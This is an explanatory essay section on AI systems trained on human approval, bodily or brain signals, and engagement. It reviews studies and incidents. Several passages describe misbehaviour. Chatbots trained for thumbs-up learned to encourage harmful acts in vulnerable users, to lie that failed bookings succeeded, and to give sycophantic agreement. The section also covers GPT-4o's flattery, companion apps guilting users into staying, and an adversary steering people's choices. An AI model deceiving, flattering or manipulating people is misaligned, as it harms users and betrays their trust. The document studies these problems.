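In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues showed five people computer characters moving around in simple grid games. They found it impractical in complex games to record a brain response to every move the agent made while it learned, so they recorded responses to randomly generated demonstrations beforehand and used them to construct an extra reward. The agent learned 2.25 times as fast with this reward as without it, and the method needed about three quarters fewer brain responses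 than recording one for every move would have. The researchers wanted to reduce the burden on people, and recording the responses beforehand also prevented the agent from influencing the people who judged it, at least during training.

Other systems had even less scope to provoke people. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow at the front of the brain in 25 people who watched or controlled game characters and a robot. They trained classifiers to tell good performance from bad, with moderate success, but had not yet used them to train an agent. The robot in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* learned from data collected in advance. It could only show a happy, angry or neutral face and raise, lower or maintain the game's difficulty. An angry face might upset someone, but none of these actions is likely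 to startle people.

The benign results are real, but they are weak evidence that a physiological reward is harmless, because the designers either rewarded the absence of a stress or error response or gave the agent no living person to influence, and often did both.

### Language models trained for approval

Agents in chatbot experiments had far more freedom. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models, programs that generate text, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held conversations, received positive or negative ratings, and then trained on them.

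The researchers created four kinds of conversation:

- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
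- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The model learned these strategies within a few rounds, although its initial behavior outside the advice conversations was almost entirely good. It explored only through the ordinary randomness in its answers. Safety training had made harmful answers rare, but evidently not rare enough to keep the model from learning that they earned approval.

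Few real users would approve of a therapist recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful advice. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users appeared independent. Even when the vulnerable users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

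As a simplified example, suppose that 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice wins approval from 98% of users, while a model that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it prefers wins approval from all of them. Encouraging everyone would win approval from only 2%. Targeting adds just two percentage points over giving everyone sound advice, but the model still learned to do it in training. According to Williams and colleagues, the model did not need to be told that the users were gullible, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them.

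### Attempts to stop it

Mixing in standard safety examples did little to fix the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's.

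The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but more often steered users away from booking at all, a way of winning approval that is harder to notice and that the filter didn't penalise.

Williams and colleagues then had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes misread the user's description to do so. The training had not included written reasoning, so the model had not been rewarded for these justifications. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produces an answer, and the researchers do not treat these passages as proof that the model intended to manipulate anyone. An agent that had learned to startle people could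 likewise give a reassuring explanation for doing so.

### Later evidence

Williams and colleagues obtained similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. They also expected manipulation to get worse when a model could plan over a longer conversation, but in exploratory experiments with up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase noticeably compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so it remains unclear whether planning over longer conversations makes manipulation worse.

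Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, which they considered costly and ethically difficult. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but misleading someone about code is very different from encouraging them to take drugs.

The later paper *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, which makes Williams and colleagues' set-up fairly realistic. It found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model give incorrect information. Here people manipulated the model, but the weakness is the same, because a few ratings can change what a model does.

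*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measured how often fifteen finished models pushed users under five conditions. The average for the open-source models ranged from 13.9% in the mildest condition to 69.3% in the strongest. Gemini-3-Flash ranged from 16.1% to 95.3%, while GPT-6.1-sol never exceeded 2.1%. Current models therefore differ widely, and a high rate is not inevitable. These figures do not show whether training on approval caused the pushing. Separate tests are also needed to establish whether a model targets vulnerable users, because a high rate could come from pushing everyone.

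### From approval to reflexes

People decide whether to give a chatbot a thumbs-up, and they can withhold it if they realise that the chatbot has misled them, so the rating usually reflects at least some of their opinion about what happened. An agent rewarded on skin conductance, which rises involuntarily with sweating, would lack even this imperfect check because the response does not reflect the person's opinion.

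Training on bodily responses also favours whatever produces the rewarded response, including behaviour that the designers had trained the model to avoid. Hiding information could earn reward here too. Just as a user who does not know that the booking failed gives a good rating, an observer who does not notice a robot's mistake produces no error signal.

Agents rewarded on involuntary responses may gain less from targeting particular people than the chatbot did. Targeting helped the chatbot because most users punished harmful advice. A sudden loud noise makes most people sweat, so an agent rewarded for sweat could do well by startling everyone. Targeting would help more with subtler stimuli. Only half of the viewers in the study by McPhetres and colleagues had goosebumps, for example, and an agent with access to people's histories might learn which videos give which people goosebumps. It could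 also learn who stops using a product after being startled and who keeps using it.

The simulated users also kept responding to flattery however often it was repeated. In real people, skin conductance responses weaken when a stimulus repeats, and a response model built from first reactions would not capture this. An agent trained on such a model could learn to repeat a noise that people soon get used to, much as the *Pirates* agent relied on a rise in arousal that would have ended after a few seconds.

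## Experiments that adapt stimuli to living people

An optimizer working with a living person gets a new reading each time it changes the stimulus, so it can detect when a stimulus has stopped working. Researchers have built several such systems, including a recent one designed to cause a reflex that people enjoy. In *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025) used brain recordings to pick songs that would give people chills, the goosebumps or shivers down the spine that can accompany intense musical pleasure. Earphones with built-in electrodes played the music and recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) from inside the ears.

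### Two models and 7,225 songs

Each of the 24 participants named three songs that had given them chills. In the laboratory they heard 90 seconds of each, mixed with excerpts from three songs that another participant had named. They pressed a key whenever they felt a chill, and after each song they rated their pleasure from 0 to 100. Their own songs produced an average of 20.7 chills and a pleasure rating of 86, compared with 6.7 chills and a rating of 57 for the other person's songs.

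Kondoh and colleagues then fitted two models to each person's data. A sound model predicts pleasure from the acoustic features of a song. A brain model uses four seconds of EEG to estimate the probability that the person is hearing one of their own songs rather than someone else's. The system uses that estimate as its measure of pleasure.

The researchers used the sound model to rank 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts by each person's predicted enjoyment, accounting for similarity to the person's own songs. The system then built four playlists of seven songs from this ranking. Every playlist began with a song from the middle of the ranking as a baseline. The two enhancing playlists continued with songs from the top, and the two reducing playlists with songs from the bottom.

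In one playlist of each kind, the listener's brain signal influenced which songs came next. After every song, the system used the brain model's estimate of pleasure to retrain the sound model, then re-ranked the whole catalogue. The other two playlists kept the original ranking. Participants heard all four in random order. The table gives averages for the 20 people in the final analysis, and its chill counts exclude the baseline song.

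| Playlist | Chills | Pleasure | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing, with brain updates | 10.50 | 69.5 | 68.2 |
| Enhancing, without updates | 9.50 | 60.1 | 53.4 |
| Reducing, without updates | 6.25 | 51.1 | 43.4 |
| Reducing, with brain updates | 4.90 | 49.2 | 42.8 |

With brain updates, the enhancing playlist caused significantly more chills than the reducing playlist. No other difference in chills was statistically significant. The updates added an average of only one chill to the enhancing playlist, and people varied far more than that. They also added 9.4 points of pleasure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.6 to 22.5, so the updates may have increased pleasure a good deal or not at all.

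Kondoh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that choosing songs by brain feedback is more effective than choosing them by acoustic preferences. They point out that the enhancing playlist with updates beat the reducing playlists on many ratings, whereas the one without updates beat them on only two. This is weak support, because testing whether the updates helped requires comparing the two enhancing playlists directly, and none of the listeners' ratings differed significantly between them.

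They also argue that decoded pleasure, the brain model's estimate, was clearly higher with the updates. But the system also used this score to choose the songs. The loop reliably raised the score, but its effect on what people said they felt remains uncertain.

Listeners also found the enhancing playlist without updates significantly more exciting and absorbing than the reducing playlist with updates, yet decoded pleasure was practically the same for both, which is direct evidence that the score missed things listeners noticed. The brain model may partly have detected familiarity, because it learned to distinguish people's own favourites from a stranger's, and favourites are usually more familiar as well as more enjoyable. It correctly classified 73.6% of the EEG segments held back from training, but it was probably less accurate on new songs, because those segments came from the same six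 songs as the training data and often overlapped with training segments.

The chill counts may also be unreliable, because participants reported chills by pressing a key, and people who are enjoying the music may well press it more readily. Kondoh and colleagues did not measure goosebumps or sweat. They left out further sensors to keep the listening natural, and recommend adding them in later studies. They all work for VIE, the company that makes the earphones.

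### When the listener welcomes the response

Pleasure rose along with chills. The chill-enhancing playlist with updates also scored 16 points higher than the chill-reducing playlist with updates for relieving stress, and 14 points higher for helping people feel connected to a purpose in life. Someone who asks for chills and gets them this way has no obvious reason to object that the system targeted a reflex.

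The design made a good outcome likely. The sound model learned from pleasure ratings rather than chill counts, so the system never received a reward for chills that people didn't enjoy. Participants also supplied examples of what they liked, and the system could play only commercially successful songs. A system that counted goosebumps and could play any sound would have had more ways to go wrong.

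In two drug studies that Kondoh and colleagues describe, reported chills and skin conductance did not rise together. People who took a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors reported more chills and pleasure than people who took one that blocks them, but their skin conductance did not differ significantly. A drug that stimulates opioid receptors raised skin conductance but not reported chills. An agent rewarded for raising skin conductance would therefore choose the opioid drug.

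A simpler method did better than the brain interface. The participants' own three songs had given them about twice as many chills as the six songs in the best playlist. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers chose excerpts around the moments when people expected chills. Still, a company that only wanted to give customers chills could start by asking for their favourite songs.

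Kondoh and colleagues think the earphones would suit home use because people can wear them without medical supervision. Apart from any legal limits on brain data, little would stop a company from selling such a system. Participants gave their ratings straight after each playlist, so the ratings do not show whether people would still approve after months of listening to music selected this way.

### Letting the listener steer

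An older music system let listeners control the music through their brain activity. Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues (2019), in *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation*, wrote a program that composes music for piano, cello and bass and can shift gradually from sad to happy. Five men first listened to sad and happy passages for about three minutes while wearing an EEG headset, and the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two. The classifier's output then controlled the music, which became faster, busier and brighter if the listener's brain activity looked happier.

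The participants tried to push the music towards happy or sad for 30 seconds at a time. The researchers gave them no hints, but all five recalled emotional memories or imagined events they were looking forward to. Three achieved a significant shift in at least one direction, by a lenient statistical standard. The classifier was poor, with an average accuracy of 58% in the first session and 65% in the second, when guessing would give 50%. The one participant with musical training did best, even though his classifier had been the worst in the first session, which suggests that he learned to work around its faults.

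Ehrlich and colleagues' program translated brain activity into music by a fixed rule and did not try to maximize a score. The experiment shows that people can deliberately change some of the signals that other systems treat as involuntary. A listener who knows what a system responds to may be able to resist it with some effort, at least for half a minute. Kondoh's participants only listened and were not asked to change their signals.

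### MindPilot

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, built a loop that works with pictures. The system shows a picture, records the EEG response and compares certain features of the response with those of a target response. Pictures that come close to the target, and others that resemble them, become more likely to appear in the next round. The system also blends successful pictures and passes the mixture to an image generator, which produces new ones. Mathematically, the system looks for the picture

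u* = argmax sim(f(g(u)), y).

Here u is a picture, g(u) is the brain's response to it, f extracts features from that response, y contains the target features, and sim measures how similar the extracted features are to the target features. "Argmax" means the picture for which this similarity is greatest.

The function g can be a living brain or a neural network that stands in for one by predicting the EEG response to a picture. Most of the paper's results come from these networks, which Li and colleagues trained on public recordings of ten people. The best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the real recordings. That is fairly good, because the recordings are so noisy that even an ideal model's correlation might be only about 0.39.

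With one of these stand-ins, average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.74 after one step and 0.85 at the best step. The best-step figure somewhat overstates the method's performance, because a user would not know in advance when to stop. No one viewed the pictures, so these results show only that the search works on a network that imitates a brain.

Li and colleagues then tested the loop on ten living participants. Each person memorised a target picture for a minute and then looked at other pictures for five seconds each. The system used only the EEG to choose which pictures came next. Participants also rated how similar each picture was to the one they had memorised. These ratings rose over ten steps and correlated with the system's similarity score.

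This is modest evidence that the loop works on real brains. Li and colleagues excluded four of the ten people from the correlation analysis because of poor recordings, but did not document a threshold for what counted as poor. In their main results, they also did not compare the rise with ratings for a random series of pictures.

The set-up also allowed something like sensor tampering. To keep up with the participants, the system skipped the slow processing that normally removes traces of eye and muscle movements from EEG. A picture that made people move their eyes in a particular way could have scored well without bringing their brain activity any closer to the target. Li and colleagues point out that quite different pictures can cause similar EEG responses, so matching the target signal doesn't guarantee that the participant's experience matches too.

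They also ran a mood experiment that used no brain signals. Participants looked at pictures from a pool of 127 for two seconds each, or at newly generated ones, and rated how they felt from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). The system used these ratings to choose what to show next, and the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 in ten steps. Much of this gain could have come from dropping the unpleasant pictures. The experiment is an example of rewarding a system on how people say they feel instead of on their physiological responses.

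### Stronger responses to flicker

The clearest case of a program using trial and error on living people to strengthen an involuntary response involves flickering images. When an image flickers four times a second, the visual part of the brain produces an electrical wave at the same rate. Viewers can look away, but otherwise they have little control over the wave. In *The VEP Booster*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wanted to make this wave as strong and clear as possible, because brain-computer interfaces rely on such signals.

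Their program showed five flickering images per round to each of five people. It scored every image by the size of the wave and by how clearly the wave stood out from background activity:

score = N(size of the wave) + N(wave ÷ background),

where N puts the two measures on a common scale. The program used the two best images to generate 20 new ones through random changes and blending, and showed the five most varied of these in the next round. Over eight rounds the images went from dark and simple to more complex, with stronger contrast.

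By the last round, the response averaged 76.5% higher than the response to ordinary images, which showed no upward trend. The size of the wave grew in all five people, by 28% to 132%. Luo and colleagues report that the response eventually levelled off and then declined slightly, possibly because of tired eyes.

This experiment comes close to showing a system that learned to provoke involuntary responses, although the score did not measure whether people liked the images. Five hours of high-contrast flicker sounds unpleasant, but the volunteers were in a study of brain signals whose agreed purpose was to produce a stronger wave, so it is hard to call this a failure of the system.

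### From monkeys to new people

Researchers first worked out many of these methods on monkeys. Bashivan and colleagues (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, created images to control groups of neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the brain's visual pathway. They recorded neurons in three macaques, used an image-recognition network to model each recording site, and then generated pixel patterns that the model predicted would make a site highly active (*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*). Bashivan and colleagues call the method "not yet perfect", but they achieved unprecedented independent control of neural sites, even those that respond to overlapping parts of the scene.

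Other experiments searched for images using a living neuron's firing rate as the score. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, monkeys with implanted electrodes saw each image for a tenth of a second, and a program used the scores to propose the next batch. Like a player's skin conductance, the firing rate does not measure the subject's welfare.

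Similar methods work on people, and with language as well as images. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) measured brain responses to 1,000 sentences and fitted a GPT-based model to predict how strongly the brain's language areas respond to a sentence. They then used the model to choose new sentences that should produce an especially strong or weak response. The sentences had the intended effects in people whose data had not been used to build the model. They report that the response depended largely on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. A strong response therefore does not show that a sentence is worth reading.

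In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) targeted the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that reacts to emotional faces and plays a part in anxiety and depression. They began with 65 photographs that models based on eight people's brain scans predicted would have almost no effect on it. A program altered each photograph step by step to raise the predicted response, and made a second version to lower it.

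The versions meant to raise the response turned mostly into human faces with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. The versions meant to lower it became buildings and vehicles. Nobody had told the program to use faces, a known trigger of the amygdala. It arrived at them just by optimizing the predicted response.

Six new people then looked at the images in a brain scanner. The images designed to raise the amygdala's response did raise it compared with the original photographs. The ones designed to lower it had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their program could exploit errors in its models, as the *Pirates* agent did, but the scans show that the increase was real.

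However, the generated faces raised the amygdala's response no more than the 65 most promising photographs Chen and colleagues had picked from a collection of 72,000. If the program had created superstimuli, they should have raised it more. The test was not designed to produce the most extreme images possible, since the researchers stopped each search early to keep the pictures varied and used an average of eight people's models instead of a model of each viewer. Even so, for this brain region, a company with a large library of photographs might gain little from generating new images.

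### An adversary for human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran the most direct test of whether an agent trained on a model of people can steer real people. They studied choices rather than bodily responses. They trained a neural network to predict people's decisions in a simple task, then trained a second program, the adversary, to push the predicted decisions towards a goal. Finally, they tested the adversary on online volunteers.

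In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face worth one cent sometimes followed. The adversary had to make people prefer one particular square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole task. It decided before every choice which squares would pay. The 157 participants chose the adversary's target 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards.

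Simulations show how the adversary did this. It typically put several rewards on the target at the start, until the person had settled into choosing it. It then placed rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to pick it, so those rewards went unseen. If the person strayed, it briefly put rewards on the target more often. With people who tended to switch back after an unrewarded try, it placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

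The adversary had learned something specific to people. In simulation, it won 76% of choices from the network trained on human decisions, whereas an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm won 58%. With real people it won 70%, a small drop from the simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues had kept the network small to limit its errors in situations that its training data did not cover.

Another of their tasks comes closer to a reflex. People had to press the space bar quickly for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. After many presses in a row, it is easy to press without thinking. The adversary could only rearrange the order of the signals, and received no information about how the person was doing. With random sequences, people made an average of 9.5 errors in 350 trials. With the adversary's sequences, a group of 139 people averaged 11.7, about 23% more. The adversary placed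 more of the rare signals late in the task, when people were more likely to slip up, but not all at the end, presumably because people would then have been on their guard.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could give some to the adversary. The amount given tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A second version, trained to equalize both sides' earnings, also repaid generously at first to encourage investment, but then repaid in proportion to what people invested. It left a smaller gap in earnings than the first version or random repayments did.

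The two versions had the same design and learned from the same data about people, and differed only in their reward. The ability to predict and influence human responses served people's interests in one version and worked against them in the other. The experiment also shows that an agent can become good at steering people without practicing on them live, which makes it harder to dismiss results from agents trained only on response models. However, the experiment involved choices, which people can reconsider more easily than reflexes.

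### Longer use and a wider choice of stimuli

Together, these experiments show that a program can adapt what people see or hear to raise a chosen neural response, and probably the chills they report too. They are much less informative about the effects of daily use. Kondoh's participants listened for about 40 minutes, and Luo's experiment took about five hours per person. Neither response kept rising. Decoded pleasure tended to fall from song to song, which Kondoh and colleagues suspect was due to fatigue or to changes in the ear. Over several months, a system might stop targeting a response that had weakened, or it might move on to stronger stimuli, but these sessions were too short to test this.

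The researchers also told each program which response to aim for, and usually gave it a narrow range of stimuli. Kondoh's system had only songs in its catalogue, so it could not have startled anyone with a loud noise. Chen's program found emotional faces without any hint, so a program can discover a trigger that nobody specified. But it had a model of the amygdala and explicit instructions to raise the amygdala's response, and an agent told only to keep a player excited would have neither.

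The worst harm documented in these experiments is a financial loss in the investment game. A participant who kept every unit would have earned $2, so the most anyone could lose by investing was $2. Ethics committees approved the studies by Kondoh, Li, Ehrlich and Dezfouli, and the participants had agreed to take part. These safeguards are appropriate, but they make published experiments unlikely to contain the harmful case, even if it is easy to produce. A fairly mild experiment could still help. Researchers could let a system choose between songs that a person likes and sudden but harmless noises, reward it only for skin conductance, and ask the person a week later whether they would want to use it again.

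## What deployed products show

Some products that measure the body only display the reading, as a watch may do with its owner's pulse. Others, such as HeartFortress and Valve's experimental version of *Left 4 Dead 2*, adapt to the reading by fixed rules, so neither of these could learn to provoke anyone.

The system that Kondoh and colleagues tested comes closer, because it kept learning from listeners' brain signals to make playlists that give them chills, but the study was small. Experiments like these don't show whether any headset, car or game on sale learns from a bodily reward, and a customer would find it hard to tell. If a horror game gets louder when the player's pulse drops, the player can't hear whether a designer wrote that rule or the program learned it.

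Products that learn from clicks, ratings and time spent are much easier to study. These actions are voluntary, unlike sweating, but people often take them quickly and with little thought. Defenders of these products usually argue that people engage with what they value, so a system that learns to increase engagement also learns to serve its users.

### Twitter's ranking of posts

Twitter (now X) ranked the tweets in its main timeline by how likely each user was to engage with them. In April 2023 the ranking relied on predictions of ten behaviours, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined which tweets this kind of ranking favoured and whether users wanted to see them, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

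Earlier studies had found that emotional tweets attract more engagement, but that doesn't show that a ranking program promotes them, since users may follow emotional accounts. Milli and colleagues therefore collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023: the first ten that the ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. A browser extension covered the screen during collection so users could not read the ranked tweets in advance. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

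The table gives the difference in scores between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones. It is measured in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the scores for the most recent tweets were spread. A positive number means the ranked tweets scored higher.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 | 0.37 |
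| Reader wants to see such tweets | 0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers of the ranked tweets reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to increase happiness and reduce the other three feelings, because social media companies test their rankings on live users and look for those that bring people back. The ranking seems to have favoured tweets that stirred people up, pleasantly or not, much as a reward for arousal might. However, the study measured feelings by questionnaire and did not record readers' sweat or pulse.

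The idea that people engage with what they value fits tweets as a whole fairly well. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones, and Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. The idea fits political tweets poorly, because the ranking picked angrier ones that users wanted less than the most recent ones.

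Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the roughly twenty tweets each reader had judged and kept the ten the reader most wanted. This selection contained less anger and more happiness than Twitter's. It was also less hostile, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A timeline built from what people say they want might therefore be calmer but more one-sided.

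Twitter's engineers chose which behaviours to predict, and they did not have to target anger for the ranking to show users more of it. But the audit compared timelines at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the program began to rank anger higher as it learned. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The effects may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Guess and colleagues, which found that the rankings on Facebook and Instagram made no significant difference to users' political hostility over periods of up to three months.

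### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an updated version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and has itself described how the training went wrong. The new version was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such a model on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

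An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings carry a weight of w and the main signal carries the rest, the total scores are

frank = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w
flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The flattering answer scores higher once w, the weight on the ratings, exceeds about 0.43. Two changes that each moved a quarter of the weight to the ratings would be harmless separately, but together they would bring w to 0.5 and teach the model to flatter.

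Before OpenAI finished releasing the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests tracked flattery specifically. OpenAI went with the positive results and finished the release on April 25, a launch it has since called "the wrong call". It began restoring the previous version on April 28.

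OpenAI's case is better evidence than the Twitter audit that learning, rather than a designer's intention, produced an unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage flattery, yet training made the model flatter people more. The ratings' contribution is less certain. OpenAI wrote that the ratings had likely amplified the shift, but it did not report a comparison between models trained with and without them. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots trained for approval learned to encourage harmful behaviour, which makes it plausible that the ratings mattered.

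The users who tried the GPT-4o update may well have enjoyed it. A person can like one flattering answer and still be worse off after a month of them, but a rating given on the spot measures only whether they liked the answer. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI did not report in its later account how many users objected, so perhaps most of them would have gone on liking the new version.

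### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their developers have a reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23% of recorded conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing. Longer conversations contained farewells more often, and more than half of the longest ones did. An app can therefore often detect when an engaged user is about to leave.

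The researchers then tested six apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and say goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish produced no manipulative replies. Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it acted hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, or pressed for an answer. In about one manipulative reply in eight, it described holding the user back or refused permission to leave.

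To test whether such replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion the researchers had built. Each person then said goodbye and received one of six prepared replies. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to add one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed for 42 seconds when it pleaded with them not to go, and for 63 seconds when it pretended to grab them by the arm.

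The researchers asked participants how much they had expected to enjoy continuing, and how curious, guilty or angry they had felt. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was polite about it, as if the chatbot might take offence.

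These results are strong evidence that the extra minutes did not show what people valued. They are weaker evidence about regular users, because the participants were paid and had just started using the chatbot. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may be glad when it asks them to stay. Staying out of curiosity is also harder to interpret than staying out of anger, because a person who asks what the "one more thing" is wants to know.

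In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, with needy and coercive language having the strongest effect. Rewarding an agent for minutes per session would therefore encourage these tactics, while rewarding it for keeping customers for a year might teach it to avoid many of them.

It is unclear where the apps' replies came from. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies designed the replies to keep users from leaving, and they contrast these apps with Flourish, which was built to support wellbeing. A company could have written such lines into a chatbot's instructions or rewarded it in training when users stayed longer. But language models also imitate the text they learn from, and characters in novels often beg a lover not to go. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked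 to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so some may be possessive because a user wanted them that way.

The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges in a fresh conversation, so the apps had not learned them from the current user. They could have learned them from earlier users. Finding out whether they did would require the companies' instructions and training records, or at least a comparison of the same app before and after training on engagement.

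### DraftKings and targeted promotions

The dispute over the betting company DraftKings is about what its managers asked a model to predict. *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026) describes in detail a proposed class action that a customer filed against the company in federal court in Massachusetts on September 30, 2026. The complaint relies mostly on an investigation by The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 former employees and reviewed internal memos, messages and betting records. The complaint's claims are unproven, and no court had ruled on them as of October 5.

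According to the complaint, DraftKings began building a machine-learning model in mid-2023 to predict how promotions would affect each online casino customer's eventual wins or losses. The model used dozens of facts about each customer, including how often they played, their daily balance and how much they typically lost relative to their bets, along with a separate estimate of how likely they were to stop gambling. A higher score meant the customer was expected to lose more for each promotion.

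DraftKings allegedly labelled customers with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer offers. The "elastic" customers received extra emails, texts, notifications and offers to keep them betting. The man who sued counted about 70 or more messages in roughly 30 days, and says some offers arrived after he had gone a few days without betting. The complaint also cites former employees who said DraftKings sidelined a separate model for rating customers' risk of problem gambling.

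A model that scores customers by the predicted effect of promotions may rank someone who loses less money above someone who loses more. In an invented example, one customer loses $500 a month with or without promotions, while another loses $100 without them and $180 with them. The model would send promotions to the second customer, because they would earn the company an extra $80 from that customer and nothing extra from the first.

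DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, called it "completely false" that the company targets losing gamblers who have gambling problems, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *DraftKings CEO Says New York Times Has Been Writing 'Slanderous' Stories*. He was responding to the New York Times, not to the lawsuit. In November the company told three Democratic members of Congress that it does not target likely losers, but it withheld figures on losses and revenue, according to Tupikova (2026) in *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*. Neither denial settles whether DraftKings ranked customers by how much more they would lose after an offer, though the withheld figures might help to settle it.

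If the complaint is accurate, people chose the goal and the model learned which customers would serve it, so the targeting was not an accident of training, unlike the flattery in GPT-4o. Betting is also less like a reflex than the responses in the other cases, because it takes a decision, even when a notification prompts it. DraftKings could reasonably argue that many customers welcome a discount and bet more because of it, just as shoppers buy more in a sale. But a score based on losses would not distinguish a customer who enjoys a bargain from one who cannot stop gambling if both lose the same additional amount.

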